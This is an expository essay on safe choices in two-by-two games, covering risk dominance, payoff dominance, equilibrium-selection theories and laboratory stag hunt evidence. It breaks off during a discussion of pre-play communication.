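# Safe choices in 2x2 games: risk dominance, bounded rationality and the laboratory evidence

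## What makes a choice safe in a two-by-two game

In a two-by-two game, two people each choose between two actions, and what each earns depends on both choices. In many such games, one action pays roughly the same whatever the other person does, while the alternative can pay much more or much less. Economists tend to call the steady action safe and the alternative risky, and they have run many laboratory experiments to find out when people choose the safe one.

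Some explanations for safe choices concern tastes. People may dislike risk, or dislike ending up with less than they could have had for certain. Other explanations involve mistakes, which people plausibly make more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only a little. Sometimes the choice needs no special explanation, because the safe action has the highest average payoff against the people one is likely to meet.

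### Reading a payoff matrix

Matching pennies is the standard example of pure conflict. One player, Row, picks Up or Down. The other, Column, picks Left or Right without seeing Row's choice. A payoff matrix has one cell for each combination of choices, and each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins in the top left and bottom right cells, and Column wins in the other two. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, give the example of a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way.

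In the stag hunt, by contrast, the players have a common interest but may fail to act on it. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, credits the version below to the game theorist Robert Aumann.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Bank runs and the adoption of a technology that needs many users have a similar structure.

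A *best response* is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. In the stag hunt, the best response to Stag is Stag (9 beats 8) and the best response to Hare is Hare (7 beats 0). An action *dominates* another if it pays more whatever the other player does. Neither game above has a dominant action, but the prisoner's dilemma does. In the version that Charness ran as a control, A paid 70 and B paid 10 if the other player chose A, and A paid 120 and B paid 90 if the other player chose B. Subjects chose B only about 10% of the time, even though one member of each pair had first sent the other a written message, usually announcing B. A dominant action makes play easy to predict, so safety matters only in games that don't have one.

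A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both choose Stag, or both choose Hare. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would gain by switching.

Matching pennies has an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. We can find it using the *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is q from Up and 1 − q from Down. Row is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q must be one half. By the same argument, Row plays Up with probability one half. Each player's indifference determines the other's probability.

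The stag hunt also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other player chooses Stag with probability p, the average payoff is 9p from Stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p from Hare. These are equal at p = 7/8, so for a player who cares only about average payoff, Stag is worth choosing only if they are more than 87.5% sure that the other player will choose it too.

A mixed equilibrium can describe laboratory data even if no player randomizes. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, distinguish two interpretations of it. It can be advice to a rational player who plays once, or the resting point of a learning process in two large populations whose members repeatedly meet at random. Under the second interpretation, a probability of one half may just mean that half the population chooses Up.

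### Three meanings of "safe"

Almost anyone who looks at the stag hunt will call Hare the safe choice. They may mean at least three different things by it.

People who call Hare safe may mean that it has the better guarantee. The lowest payoff from Hare is 7, and the lowest from Stag is 0. A player's *security level* is the highest payoff the player can guarantee by picking one action and sticking to it. It is the larger of the two actions' lowest payoffs, here 7. Selten and Chmura treat it as a natural benchmark because a player can enforce it whatever others do and may well see anything lower as a failure.

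Calling Hare safe may mean that its payoff varies less. Hare pays 7 or 8, a spread of 1, and Stag pays 0 or 9, a spread of 9. Goeree and colleagues use "safe" this way, for a decision with low payoff variability. This is the meaning to keep in mind, and it makes the safe choice the one whose payoff depends less on the other player.

Or they may mean that a player who chooses Hare loses little by misjudging the other player. Someone who chooses Hare against a Stag player gets 8 instead of 9, a loss of 1. Someone who chooses Stag against a Hare player gets 0 instead of 7. These losses are also the *deviation losses* of the two equilibria, the amounts a player gives up by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the theory of risk dominance builds on them. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, express much the same idea as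 the highest probability of the other player choosing Hare at which Stag is still a best response. In this game that probability is one in eight, so the Stag equilibrium is not very robust to doubt about what the other player will do.

These properties need not go together. An action that pays 3 or 10 has a better guarantee than one that pays 2 or 4, but a much wider spread. Goeree and colleagues designed a matching pennies game in which Row's safe action pays 200 or 160 cents and the risky one pays 370 or 10. The safe action has the better guarantee and the smaller spread. But the risky action is slightly safer when measured by the cost of a wrong guess, because wrongly choosing it costs Row 150 cents (10 instead of 160), while wrongly choosing the safe action costs 170 (200 instead of 370).

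In the stag hunt, Hare is the safe choice whether safety means a higher guaranteed payoff, a smaller spread of payoffs or protection against wrong guesses about the other player. So if most people in an experiment choose Hare, the result fits all three definitions and gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also doesn't show that the players were cautious. A player who cares only about average payoff and thinks there is an 80% chance of meeting a Stag player would still choose Hare, expecting 7.8 from it and 7.2 from Stag.

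### Disliking risk and disliking losses

Economists usually represent a dislike of risk with *expected utility*. The player converts each money payoff x into a utility U(x), averages the utilities, and picks the action with the higher average. A common choice of function, and the one Goeree and colleagues use, is

U(x) = x^(1−r),

where r is the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. At r = 0 utility is just money, and the player is risk neutral. With r above zero the curve flattens as x grows, so that the step from 8 to 9 is worth less than the step from 0 to 1. (At r = 1 the natural logarithm takes the place of the formula.) Take r = 0.5, which makes utility the square root of money. A coin flip between 0 and 9 then has an expected utility of 1.5, the same as a certain 2.25, although on average it pays 4.5.

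In the stag hunt, a risk-neutral player who is 90% sure the other will choose Stag expects 8.1 from Stag and 7.9 from Hare, and so chooses Stag. With the same belief, the square-root player gets an expected utility of 2.70 from Stag and about 2.81 from Hare, and so chooses Hare. The tipping point is 87.5% for the risk-neutral player and about 94% for the square-root player.

The formula is called "relative" because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the player's choices unchanged. Real people do not quite behave this way. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave subjects a menu of paired lotteries and inferred r from the point at which each subject switched to the riskier one. At ordinary laboratory stakes of several dollars, most subjects were risk averse and few were risk loving. When they scaled the real payoffs up by factors of 20, 50 and 90, risk aversion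 rose. A single r is therefore best treated as a summary of behaviour over a limited range of stakes.

*Loss aversion* is a different idea, which economists mostly take from the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The player compares each payoff with a reference point and gives a shortfall more weight than an equal gain. The result depends on where the reference point lies, which is not obvious in games where every payoff is zero or more. Selten and Chmura put it at the security level and count losses double.

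In the stag hunt, that makes 7 the reference point. Stag offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 7, which counts as 14; Hare offers a gain of 1 or nothing. With the same 90% belief as before, Stag is worth 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 and Hare 0.9, so the loss-averse player chooses Hare as well. The tipping point is 14/15, or about 93%, compared with 94% under risk aversion with r = 0.5. That difference is too small to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. Risk aversion and loss aversion can be told apart only in other games, because curvature affects comparisons between any two payoffs, while loss aversion puts a kink at one payoff.

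### How the experiments work

The typical experiment seats students at separate terminals, shows them a matrix, and pays them according to their choices. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) describes such sessions at the University of Manchester. Subjects heard the instructions, took a quiz on them, and had 30 seconds for each choice. They earned one pound for every 1,400 points and were paid privately in cash. They made £8.20 on average for less than an hour, when local bar work paid about £4 an hour. Real payment matters especially for questions of risk. Holt and Laury found that scaling up the payoffs made little difference when the high payoffs were hypothetical.

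Money is not the same as utility, and some experimenters have tried to correct for the difference by paying players in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Expected utility is linear in the probability of winning the prize, so in theory a player who earns tickets should act as if risk neutral. Dal Bó and colleagues found that this procedure did not change behaviour in stag hunts, and concluded that attitudes to risk do not drive play there. That inference depends on the procedure being valid, and Goeree and colleagues call the evidence for its validity mixed at best.

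Who plays whom, and how often, matters more than one might expect. In *one-shot play*, a person plays a given game once. Goeree and Holt (2001) collected data of this kind in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. One-shot play rules out learning and reputation, but players must guess what strangers will do. This makes correct beliefs a rather strong assumption for an equilibrium theory.

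The main alternative is *random matching*, in which people play the same game many times and the experimenter redraws the pairs each round. Players can learn how the population behaves but have little reason to build a relationship with any one partner. Often they keep *fixed roles*, so a Row player stays a Row player, which matters when the two sides have different payoffs. Goeree and colleagues ran ten rounds like this with groups of 10 to 12. Some designs deliberately prevent such learning. Subjects in *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* played 48 rounds with no feedback until the end, and their payment depended on one randomly drawn round.

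Random matching is only an approximation to meeting strangers. Clark and colleagues had ten people in each of two rooms and stopped after ten rounds, so nobody met the same partner twice. Selten and Chmura ran 200 rounds in groups of four Row and four Column players, so each pair met anonymously about 50 times. They had a good statistical reason for using small separate groups, which give more independent observations. But Dal Bó and colleagues pooled earlier stag hunt experiments and found that, among games with the same tipping point, subjects chose Stag more often when the same pair could expect to meet more often.

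### What an exact best responder ignores

Suppose that 88% of a population chooses Stag, and that a player knows it. Stag yields 7.92 points on average and Hare 7.88. An exact best responder chooses Stag every time for a gain of 0.04 points, just as it would for a gain of 4,000, because only the sign of the difference matters. This is an odd way to describe people. Theories of noisy choice, such as quantal response equilibrium, instead assume that people make mistakes more often when the loss is small than when it is large.

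Requiring beliefs to be correct makes it possible to check whether people chose the better action, because the observed frequencies then determine what each action was worth. Without this condition, an observer can rationalise either choice in the stag hunt by supposing a suitable belief.

A best responder's choice depends only on the sign of the difference in expected payoffs, so an experimenter can change a game a good deal without changing what a best responder should do. For example, adding 10 to both of a player's payoffs in the column where the other player chooses Hare makes Stag pay 9 or 10 and Hare pay 8 or 17. The gap between the two actions in each column stays the same, so the tipping point is still 7/8 and the wrong-guess losses are still 1 and 7. But Stag now has the better guarantee and a much smaller spread. A player who cares about guarantees would therefore switch from Hare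 to Stag, while a risk-neutral best responder would choose as before.

In a stag hunt, changing both players' payoffs in this way means that two Hare players get 17 each, which gives both a new reason to prefer that equilibrium. Games like matching pennies have only one equilibrium, so this problem does not arise, and Selten and Chmura built pairs of such games by adding constants in this way. This is a large part of why so much of the evidence about playing safe comes from games of pure conflict, which seem to have little to do with it. The question throughout is which payoff structures let an observer tell caution, error and best response apart, and what people do when they play these games.

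## Risk dominance and payoff dominance

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to supply a reason by developing a theory that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. Two of the theory's criteria bear on safe choices, and they select different equilibria in the stag hunt.

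An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Two Stag players get 9 each and two Hare players get 7 each, so the Stag equilibrium is payoff dominant. *Risk dominance* compares the deviation losses, and the Hare equilibrium is risk dominant by a wide margin.

### Comparing deviation losses

Suppose (A, A) and (B, B) are both *strict* equilibria, meaning that a player who switches away from either one gets a lower payoff if the other player doesn't switch.

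| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a, a′ | b, c′ |
| **B** | c, b′ | d, d′ |

Row's deviation loss is a − c at (A, A) and d − b at (B, B). Column's losses are a′ − c′ and d′ − b′. The equilibrium (A, A) risk dominates (B, B) if

(a − c)(a′ − c′) > (d − b)(d′ − b′).

If the inequality is reversed, (B, B) risk dominates, and if the products are equal, neither equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, each player loses 1 by leaving the Stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the Hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 49.

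In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so A is risk-dominant if a − c exceeds d − b. This is equivalent to a + b exceeding c + d, which means that A has the higher average payoff against someone who is equally likely to choose A or B. The risk-dominant action in a symmetric game is therefore the best response to a 50-50 belief. In the stag hunt, the expected payoffs under that belief are 4.5 for Stag and 7.5 for Hare.

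In an asymmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Suppose Row would lose 3 by leaving (A, A) and 1 by leaving (B, B), while Column would lose 2 and 5. The products are 6 and 5, so (A, A) is risk dominant. Adding the losses would give the opposite answer, 5 against 6, but sums depend on the units of each player's payoffs. Halving all of Column's payoffs changes the sums to 4 and 3.5, which favour (A, A), even though neither player's best responses have changed. Both products also halve, so their ranking stays the same.

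*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains what "risk" means here with an equivalent test based on beliefs. Each player needs some minimum probability that the other will choose A before A is worth choosing. If the two minimum probabilities add up to less than one, (A, A) is risk dominant. In the asymmetric example, Row needs 1/4 and Column needs 5/7, which add up to about 0.96. In the stag hunt, each hunter needs a probability of 7/8 that the other will choose Stag before choosing it too, but only 1/8 for Hare. If we draw all possible pairs of beliefs as a square, Stag is best for both hunters in 1/64 of the area and Hare is best for both in 49/64. In the rest, their best responses differ.

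### No aversion to risk is needed

The risk in "risk dominance" is the risk of misjudging the other player. The name is a little unfortunate, because the formula doesn't include anyone's attitude to risk. A hunter who chooses Hare because he believes the other is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare is just picking the higher average payoff.

The risk-dominant action is not always the safe choice. In the altered stag hunt, where Stag pays 9 or 10 and Hare pays 8 or 17, Stag is the safe choice, but Hare is still risk dominant because the deviation losses are the same as in the ordinary stag hunt. In the ordinary game Hare is both, which is probably why people so often treat the two as one idea.

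Risk aversion can still matter because the formula takes utilities, while experimenters usually have only money payoffs. The two are interchangeable only for risk-neutral players. In a milder stag hunt, for example, Stag still pays 9 or 0, but Hare pays 5 against Stag and 3 against Hare. In money, the deviation losses are 4 at the Stag equilibrium and 3 at the Hare equilibrium, so Stag is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. With square-root utility (r = 0.5), the losses become 3 − 2.24 = 0.76 and 1.73, so Hare is risk dominant instead. Risk dominance switches to Hare at an r of only about 0.15.

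In the original stag hunt the same calculation gives 0.17 and 2.65, so concave utility only strengthens the case for Hare. Choosing Hare may therefore be a sign of some risk aversion in the milder game, but not in the original. If a matrix already contains utilities, applying a concave function to them would count risk aversion twice.

### Four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten showed that the product formula follows from four axioms, which van Damme's survey restates for games with two strict equilibria.

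The first axiom requires that in each game either exactly one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does. This assumes that the payoffs alone determine dominance, whatever the players' history or local customs. Under the second axiom, neither equilibrium dominates if the players are in symmetric positions and disagree about which equilibrium is better, because being labelled Row or Column gives a player no priority.

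The most important axiom is the third, best-reply invariance, which requires two games to get the same verdict if every belief has the same best responses in both. The size of the payoffs at an equilibrium is therefore irrelevant in itself. In the altered stag hunt, where Hare yields 8 or 17, the payoff-dominant equilibrium has switched from Stag to Hare, but all best responses have stayed the same. Accepting the axiom therefore rules out using payoff dominance to choose between equilibria. Van Damme points out that Harsanyi and Selten's complete theory violates the axiom because it uses payoff comparisons.

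The fourth axiom is monotonicity. If (A, A) already dominates or ties, and one player's payoff there rises while all other payoffs stay fixed, then (A, A) must dominate.

The proof starts with best-reply invariance, which lets us subtract constants until every payoff off the diagonal is zero, leaving only the deviation losses, and then multiply one player's payoffs by any positive number. If the two products of losses are equal, some multiple turns the game into a mirror-image conflict, in which Row's losses are, say, 3 and 1 and Column's are 1 and 3. By the second axiom, this is a tie. Raising a payoff at (A, A) then raises the product for (A, A), and monotonicity breaks the tie in its favour. The third axiom is the weak point, if there is one, because someone who thinks that people are drawn to an equilibrium because its payoffs are high has no reason to accept it.

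### Aumann's argument about promises

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance when the two conflicted. They assumed that rational players can rely on each other's rationality to reach an outcome better for everyone, so their theory selects Stag in the stag hunt. They considered risk dominance relevant when players are uncertain what the others will do, and a uniquely best equilibrium seemed to them to remove that uncertainty.

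Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to choose Stag would not enforce itself, even though neither hunter would gain by breaking it if the other kept it. A hunter who plans to choose Stag wants the other to do the same, because that brings 9 instead of 0. A hunter who secretly plans to choose Hare also wants the other to choose Stag, because that brings 8 instead of 7. Both would promise to choose Stag, so the promise gives no information about what the speaker will do. A listener who was not already at least 87.5% sure that the speaker would choose Stag should therefore still choose Hare.

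Aumann's argument depends on Hare paying 8 when the other hunter chooses Stag but only 7 when the other chooses Hare. Adding 1.5 to both payoffs in the Hare column makes Stag pay 9 or 1.5 and Hare pay 8 or 8.5. The deviation losses are still 1 and 7, so Hare is as risk dominant as before, and the Stag equilibrium still pays more, 9 against 8.5. But a hunter who plans to choose Hare now wants the other to choose Hare too, and so has no reason to falsely promise Stag. Aumann's argument therefore no longer applies. It removes one reason to expect payoff dominance in some games, but it does not make a positive case for risk dominance. The experiments of Clark and colleagues support the idea that the effect of talk depends on whether a hunter who chooses Hare gains when the other chooses Stag.

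Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed with Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead people to the efficient outcome anyway, according to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an earlier version of the paper in which Charness tested this.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, defend the view that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" A hunter who reasons this way looks for the best outcome for the pair, sees that this is for both to choose Stag, and then chooses Stag. To rule out Hare this way, the hunters have to treat the pair as the unit that decides. Caring about the other hunter's payoff as much as one's own would not be enough, since both choosing Stag and both choosing Hare would still be equilibria.

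This does yield Stag, provided that each hunter knows the other reasons in the same way. But Gold and Colman see large and probably insuperable obstacles to proving that rationality requires a person to think as a member of the pair, and they look to morality for a better foundation. This is close to the position Harsanyi and Selten had taken on payoff dominance in their postscript. They discussed Aumann's argument there and conceded that "free communication among the players in itself might not help". They wrote that anyone who considers payoff dominance part of rationality must build it into the concept explicitly.

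### Harsanyi changes his mind

In 1995 Harsanyi stopped giving priority to payoff dominance. Gold and Colman trace the change to a footnote in which he says Aumann's argument convinced him. The theory he proposed that year, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. It uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. Unlike in the 1988 theory, all the equilibria are compared at once, and the selection does not depend on which of them gives every player a higher payoff.

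Abandoning payoff dominance does not by itself make a 50-50 belief rational. In the Hi-Lo game, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. High is the best response to a 50-50 belief, and in experiments nearly everyone chooses it. But Gold and Colman object to justifying High this way. If the belief leads each player to choose High, each can work out that the other will do the same. Both should then expect High for certain, so the 50-50 belief was wrong. The same objection applies to using a 50-50 belief to justify Hare in the stag hunt.

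Harsanyi and Selten's own derivation avoids the contradiction by treating the first belief as provisional. Each hunter begins by supposing that the other knows which equilibrium will occur, and assigns probability z to the Stag equilibrium. A hunter with z above 7/8 would choose Stag. Neither knows the other's z, so each treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and expects the other to choose Stag with probability 1/8. The best response is Hare. In a second stage, which Harsanyi and Selten call the tracing procedure, the hunters gradually replace these first expectations with what the other plans to do. Both plan to choose Hare, so Hare remains the best response throughout and the procedure ends at the Hare equilibrium. The final beliefs are consistent, but the first stage still relies on treating unknown values as equally likely.

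Three other arguments lead to risk dominance without that assumption about the other player's choice. One starts from uncertainty about the payoffs, another from occasional mistakes in a population, and the third from noisy choices that gradually become exact.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

In a *global game*, the players don't know the exact payoffs, and each observes them with a slightly different error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in two-by-two games, as these errors shrink toward zero, eliminating dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

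To apply the argument to the stag hunt, suppose Hare yields x against Hare and x + 1 against Stag, while Stag still yields 9 against Stag and 0 against Hare. The original game has x = 7. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability s, the expected payoff is x + s from Hare and 9s from Stag, so Hare is better when x is greater than 8s. When x is known and lies between 0 and 8, the game has two strict equilibria.

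Now suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 9, and that each hunter sees it with an independent error of at most 0.1.

1. A hunter whose reading is above 8 chooses Hare, whatever the other does. One whose reading is below 0 chooses Stag.
2. Consider a hunter who reads exactly 8. The other's reading is as likely to be higher as lower, so the other chooses Hare with a probability of at least one half. Then s is at most one half, and Hare is better for any x above 4. A reading of 8 is far above that, so Hare must also be the better choice at readings a little below 8.
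3. Both hunters can work this out, which moves the border down again. It keeps moving until a hunter at the border is indifferent, at x = 4. From the other end, the border of the region where Stag is the only reasonable choice climbs from 0 to 4 in the same way.

The two deviation losses, 8 − x and x, are equal at x = 4. So the hunters choose Stag below 4 and Hare above it, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case. At a reading of 7, each hunter chooses Hare even though each is certain that two Stag players would earn more than two Hare players.

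Probably nobody reasons like this. Two readings can differ by at most 0.2, so each round moves the border by at most 0.2, and getting from 8 down to 7 takes at least five rounds of reasoning about the other player's reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, reply that players don't have to go through these steps. In a symmetric game, someone who treats the other player's two choices as equally likely will act as the theory predicts. The derivation explains why this crude belief could be part of an equilibrium, which the 50-50 rule alone could not explain.

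The result depends on the possibility of extreme values of x. If the hunters knew that x lay between 1 and 7, neither action would be dominant at any reading, so the elimination would never start and choosing Stag at every reading would remain an equilibrium.

Shared information can also undo it. Morris and Shin study an investment game in which not investing pays 0, and investing pays θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not. Risk dominance sets the cutoff at θ = 1/2. Suppose that θ varies around a public forecast with standard deviation τ, and that each player's private reading of it has an error with standard deviation σ. They show that a unique equilibrium is guaranteed only if

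(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the public forecast is too precise compared with the private readings, both players know nearly the same thing, and the two equilibria can return.

Even a unique equilibrium need not be the risk-dominant one. *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides by Yildiz, lets both kinds of uncertainty shrink together in a fixed relation. The cutoff then depends on the public forecast and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In his formula, a forecast of 0 raises the cutoff to about 0.78. When the uncertainty is tiny, the players learn almost nothing new about θ from the forecast, but each still expects the other to have had a slightly worse reading, which is enough to discourage investment.

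Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and small doubts about the payoffs select the same equilibrium in two-by-two games, but they can disagree in larger games. Van Damme describes a stag hunt with n players in which the risky action pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always pays x. With three players, risk dominance favours the risky action when x is below about 0.38, while small doubts about the payoffs favour it only below 1/3, so the two methods disagree at x = 0.35. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that in games with more players or more actions, the outcome may also depend on the exact form of the errors.

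### Rare mistakes in a population

The second route requires much less of the players. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modelled a finite population in which successful strategies spread and players occasionally switch at random. These random switches, called mutations, can represent mistakes or experiments. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict symmetric equilibria, the population spends almost all its time in the long run at the risk-dominant one, provided mutations are rare enough. An equilibrium selected in this way is called *stochastically stable*. Peyton Young developed a closely related theory in the same year.

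In a population of 80 people who play the stag hunt with each other, each person chooses the best response to what the other 79 did in the previous period. If everyone is choosing Stag, ten simultaneous mistakes are enough to make the remaining Stag players switch to Hare, because each of them then faces 69 Stag players out of 79, or 87.3%, just below the 87.5% that makes Stag worthwhile. If everyone is choosing Hare, it takes seventy mistakes to make Stag the best response. If each person makes a mistake with small probability ε, the probability of the first event is of order ε¹⁰ and that of the second is of order ε⁷⁰. As ε shrinks, both moves become rare, but the move from Hare to Stag becomes so much rarer that the population is nearly always at Hare.

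Kandori and colleagues also note that risk dominance and payoff dominance do not conflict when both actions have the same worst payoff. A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium then gets that same payoff, so the player loses more by deviating from the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. If each of the 80 people makes a mistake 1% of the time, ten or more mistakes in the same period happen roughly once in a hundred million periods. A laboratory session of 200 rounds is far shorter than that, so where it ends will depend mostly on how people play at the start. The result also relies on people moving towards best responses. If they imitate whoever earned the most, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can survive instead.

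A more basic objection is that rare mistakes narrow down the equilibria only if the theorist restricts how mistake rates vary from one state of the population to another, as Bergin and Lipman (1996) showed in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. In the example, suppose people make mistakes with probability ε when everyone is choosing Hare, but only ε⁸ when everyone is choosing Stag. Leaving Stag still takes ten mistakes, but their joint probability is now of the order of ε⁸⁰, smaller than the ε⁷⁰ for leaving Hare, so the population stays at Stag.

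Van Damme and the economist Jörgen Weibull argued in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* that mistake rates should vary in the opposite direction. If people take more care when a mistake lowers their payoff more, they will make fewer mistakes at the Hare equilibrium, where a mistake lowers it by 7, than at the Stag equilibrium, where it does so by 1. That makes the risk-dominant equilibrium even harder to leave. They warn that this reasoning doesn't carry over to asymmetric games or to other kinds of adjustment. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, traces their result to the assumption that people consider payoff losses when deciding how careful to be.

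Another defence makes no such assumption. *Contagion and state dependent mutations* proves that when people interact only with their neighbours, the risk-dominant equilibrium wins for any given pattern of mistake rates, as long as the population is large enough. Bergin and Lipman's objection is mathematically sound, but in the plain stag hunt the mistake rates needed to select Stag look implausible, because people would have to be much more careful when a mistake would reduce their payoff by less.

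### Noise that fades away

The third route uses the logit form of quantal response equilibrium, in which a noise parameter μ governs how often players err and each player correctly anticipates the other's errors. If p is the probability of Stag, the equilibrium condition in the stag hunt is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (8p − 7)/μ,

where 8p − 7 is the expected payoff of Stag minus that of Hare. When μ is very large, choices are close to random and p is close to one half. We can then lower μ gradually and follow the solution. It falls to 30% Stag at μ = 5.4, to 10% at μ = 2.8 and to 1% at μ = 1.5, and it approaches zero as the noise vanishes.

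The path can't reach Stag because it would have to cross p = 1/2. There the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is −3/μ, so no solution exists. In any symmetric game with two strict equilibria, the path moves from 1/2 towards the action that does better against a 50-50 opponent and stays on that side, so it ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The selection comes from following this path, not from low noise itself. Once μ is below about 0.22, the equation has two more solutions, one of which approaches the Stag equilibrium as the noise disappears. A group that starts by choosing at random and slowly becomes more precise should arrive at Hare, but a group that already usually chooses Stag and makes few mistakes has no reason to switch.

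In asymmetric games, even the path that starts from random choice can end at an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. In the earlier example, Row loses 3 by leaving (A, A) and 1 by leaving (B, B), while Column loses 2 and 5. The products of these losses are 6 for (A, A) and 5 for (B, B), so (A, A) is risk-dominant. At μ = 2, Row chooses A 56% of the time and Column 37%. At μ = 1.2, these shares are down to 42% and 15%, and the path then continues to (B, B). Column has more money at stake, so Column's choices become precise sooner, and Row adapts to them. Halving all of Column's payoffs makes the path end at (A, A), even though it does not change which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

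## Laboratory coordination games: which equilibrium players reach

Payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria in most of the stag hunts that economists have tested, and people follow neither consistently. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, pooled ten experiments with 2,531 subjects, in which Hare was risk dominant or tied with Stag. In the average session, 61% of subjects chose Stag in the first round and 37% in the last. Sessions varied widely. In the last round, at least half the subjects chose Hare in 71% of sessions, while at least four in five chose Stag in another 18%.

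### From the first round to the last

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran the first stag hunt experiment for *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). They had already found, in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), that people don't always reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone. With payoffs rescaled for comparison with later stag hunts, Stag paid 100 if the other player also chose Stag and 0 if not, while Hare always paid 80. About 30 subjects played 22 rounds and met every other player twice, once in each role. They earned lottery tickets instead of money. The share choosing Stag fell from 57% in the first round to 3% in the last.

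This result did much to persuade economists that people end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Later experimenters varied what Hare paid. Straub, in *Risk dominance and coordination failures in static games* (1995), gave a different game to each of five groups of ten people, who played nine rounds without meeting the same partner twice. In four of the games Hare paid a fixed amount of 80, 75, 50 or 33. Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, in *Playing safe in coordination games* (2003), had 160 subjects play eight rounds, again with a new partner each time, and their games included some in which Hare paid a fixed 75 or 50. Dal Bó and colleagues obtained the original data from these and five other experiments. The table combines all the games in which Hare paid a fixed amount and the players could not talk.

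| Hare always pays | Subjects | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 69 | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 75 | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 80 | 80 | 41% | 13% |

When Hare pays a fixed amount on this scale, Stag is the better reply only if the percentage of players choosing it exceeds that amount. With Hare at 80, only 41% of players chose Stag at first, so Hare was the better reply and most people soon switched to it. With Hare at 50, 69% chose Stag at first, which made it the better reply, and the share grew. At payoffs between these, groups reached different outcomes. With Hare at 75, some groups had no Stag players left by round 8, while in others everyone chose Stag.

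A group tends to move towards whichever choice did better against its own first-round play, without anyone having to compare deviation losses. Players start out fairly hopeful that others will make the risky choice, and the tipping point determines whether they are hopeful enough for the group to move towards it.

The results of Straub's fifth game fit this account and contradict the prediction of risk dominance. Hare paid 86 against Stag and 29 against Hare, which puts the tipping point at 67% and makes Hare risk dominant. Nine of the ten subjects chose Stag in the first round, and nine in the eighth. One group of ten is very little evidence, but the same thing happened in larger experiments.

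Schmidt and colleagues also used a game in which Hare paid 80 against Stag and 60 against Hare. Its tipping point is 75%, the same as when Hare always pays 75. Only 20% of subjects chose Stag in the last round, compared with roughly 60% when Hare always paid 75. This suggests that the tipping point isn't all that matters, though with four groups of ten in each game the difference could be due to chance. Across their four games most subjects chose Stag, which they took as support for Harsanyi and Selten's original preference for payoff dominance. Cooper and his co-authors had concluded that coordination failures always occur. Much of this disagreement came from the payoffs each team chose.

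### What talking changes

In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, 100 subjects played without exchanging messages. In one game, Hare paid 80 whatever the other player chose, and the tipping point was 80%. In a second, Hare paid 90 against Stag and 70 against Hare, which put the tipping point at 87.5%. In a third, it paid 70 against Stag and 90 against Hare, which put it at 75%. About half the subjects began with Stag in each of the last two games, but nobody was choosing it by round 8.

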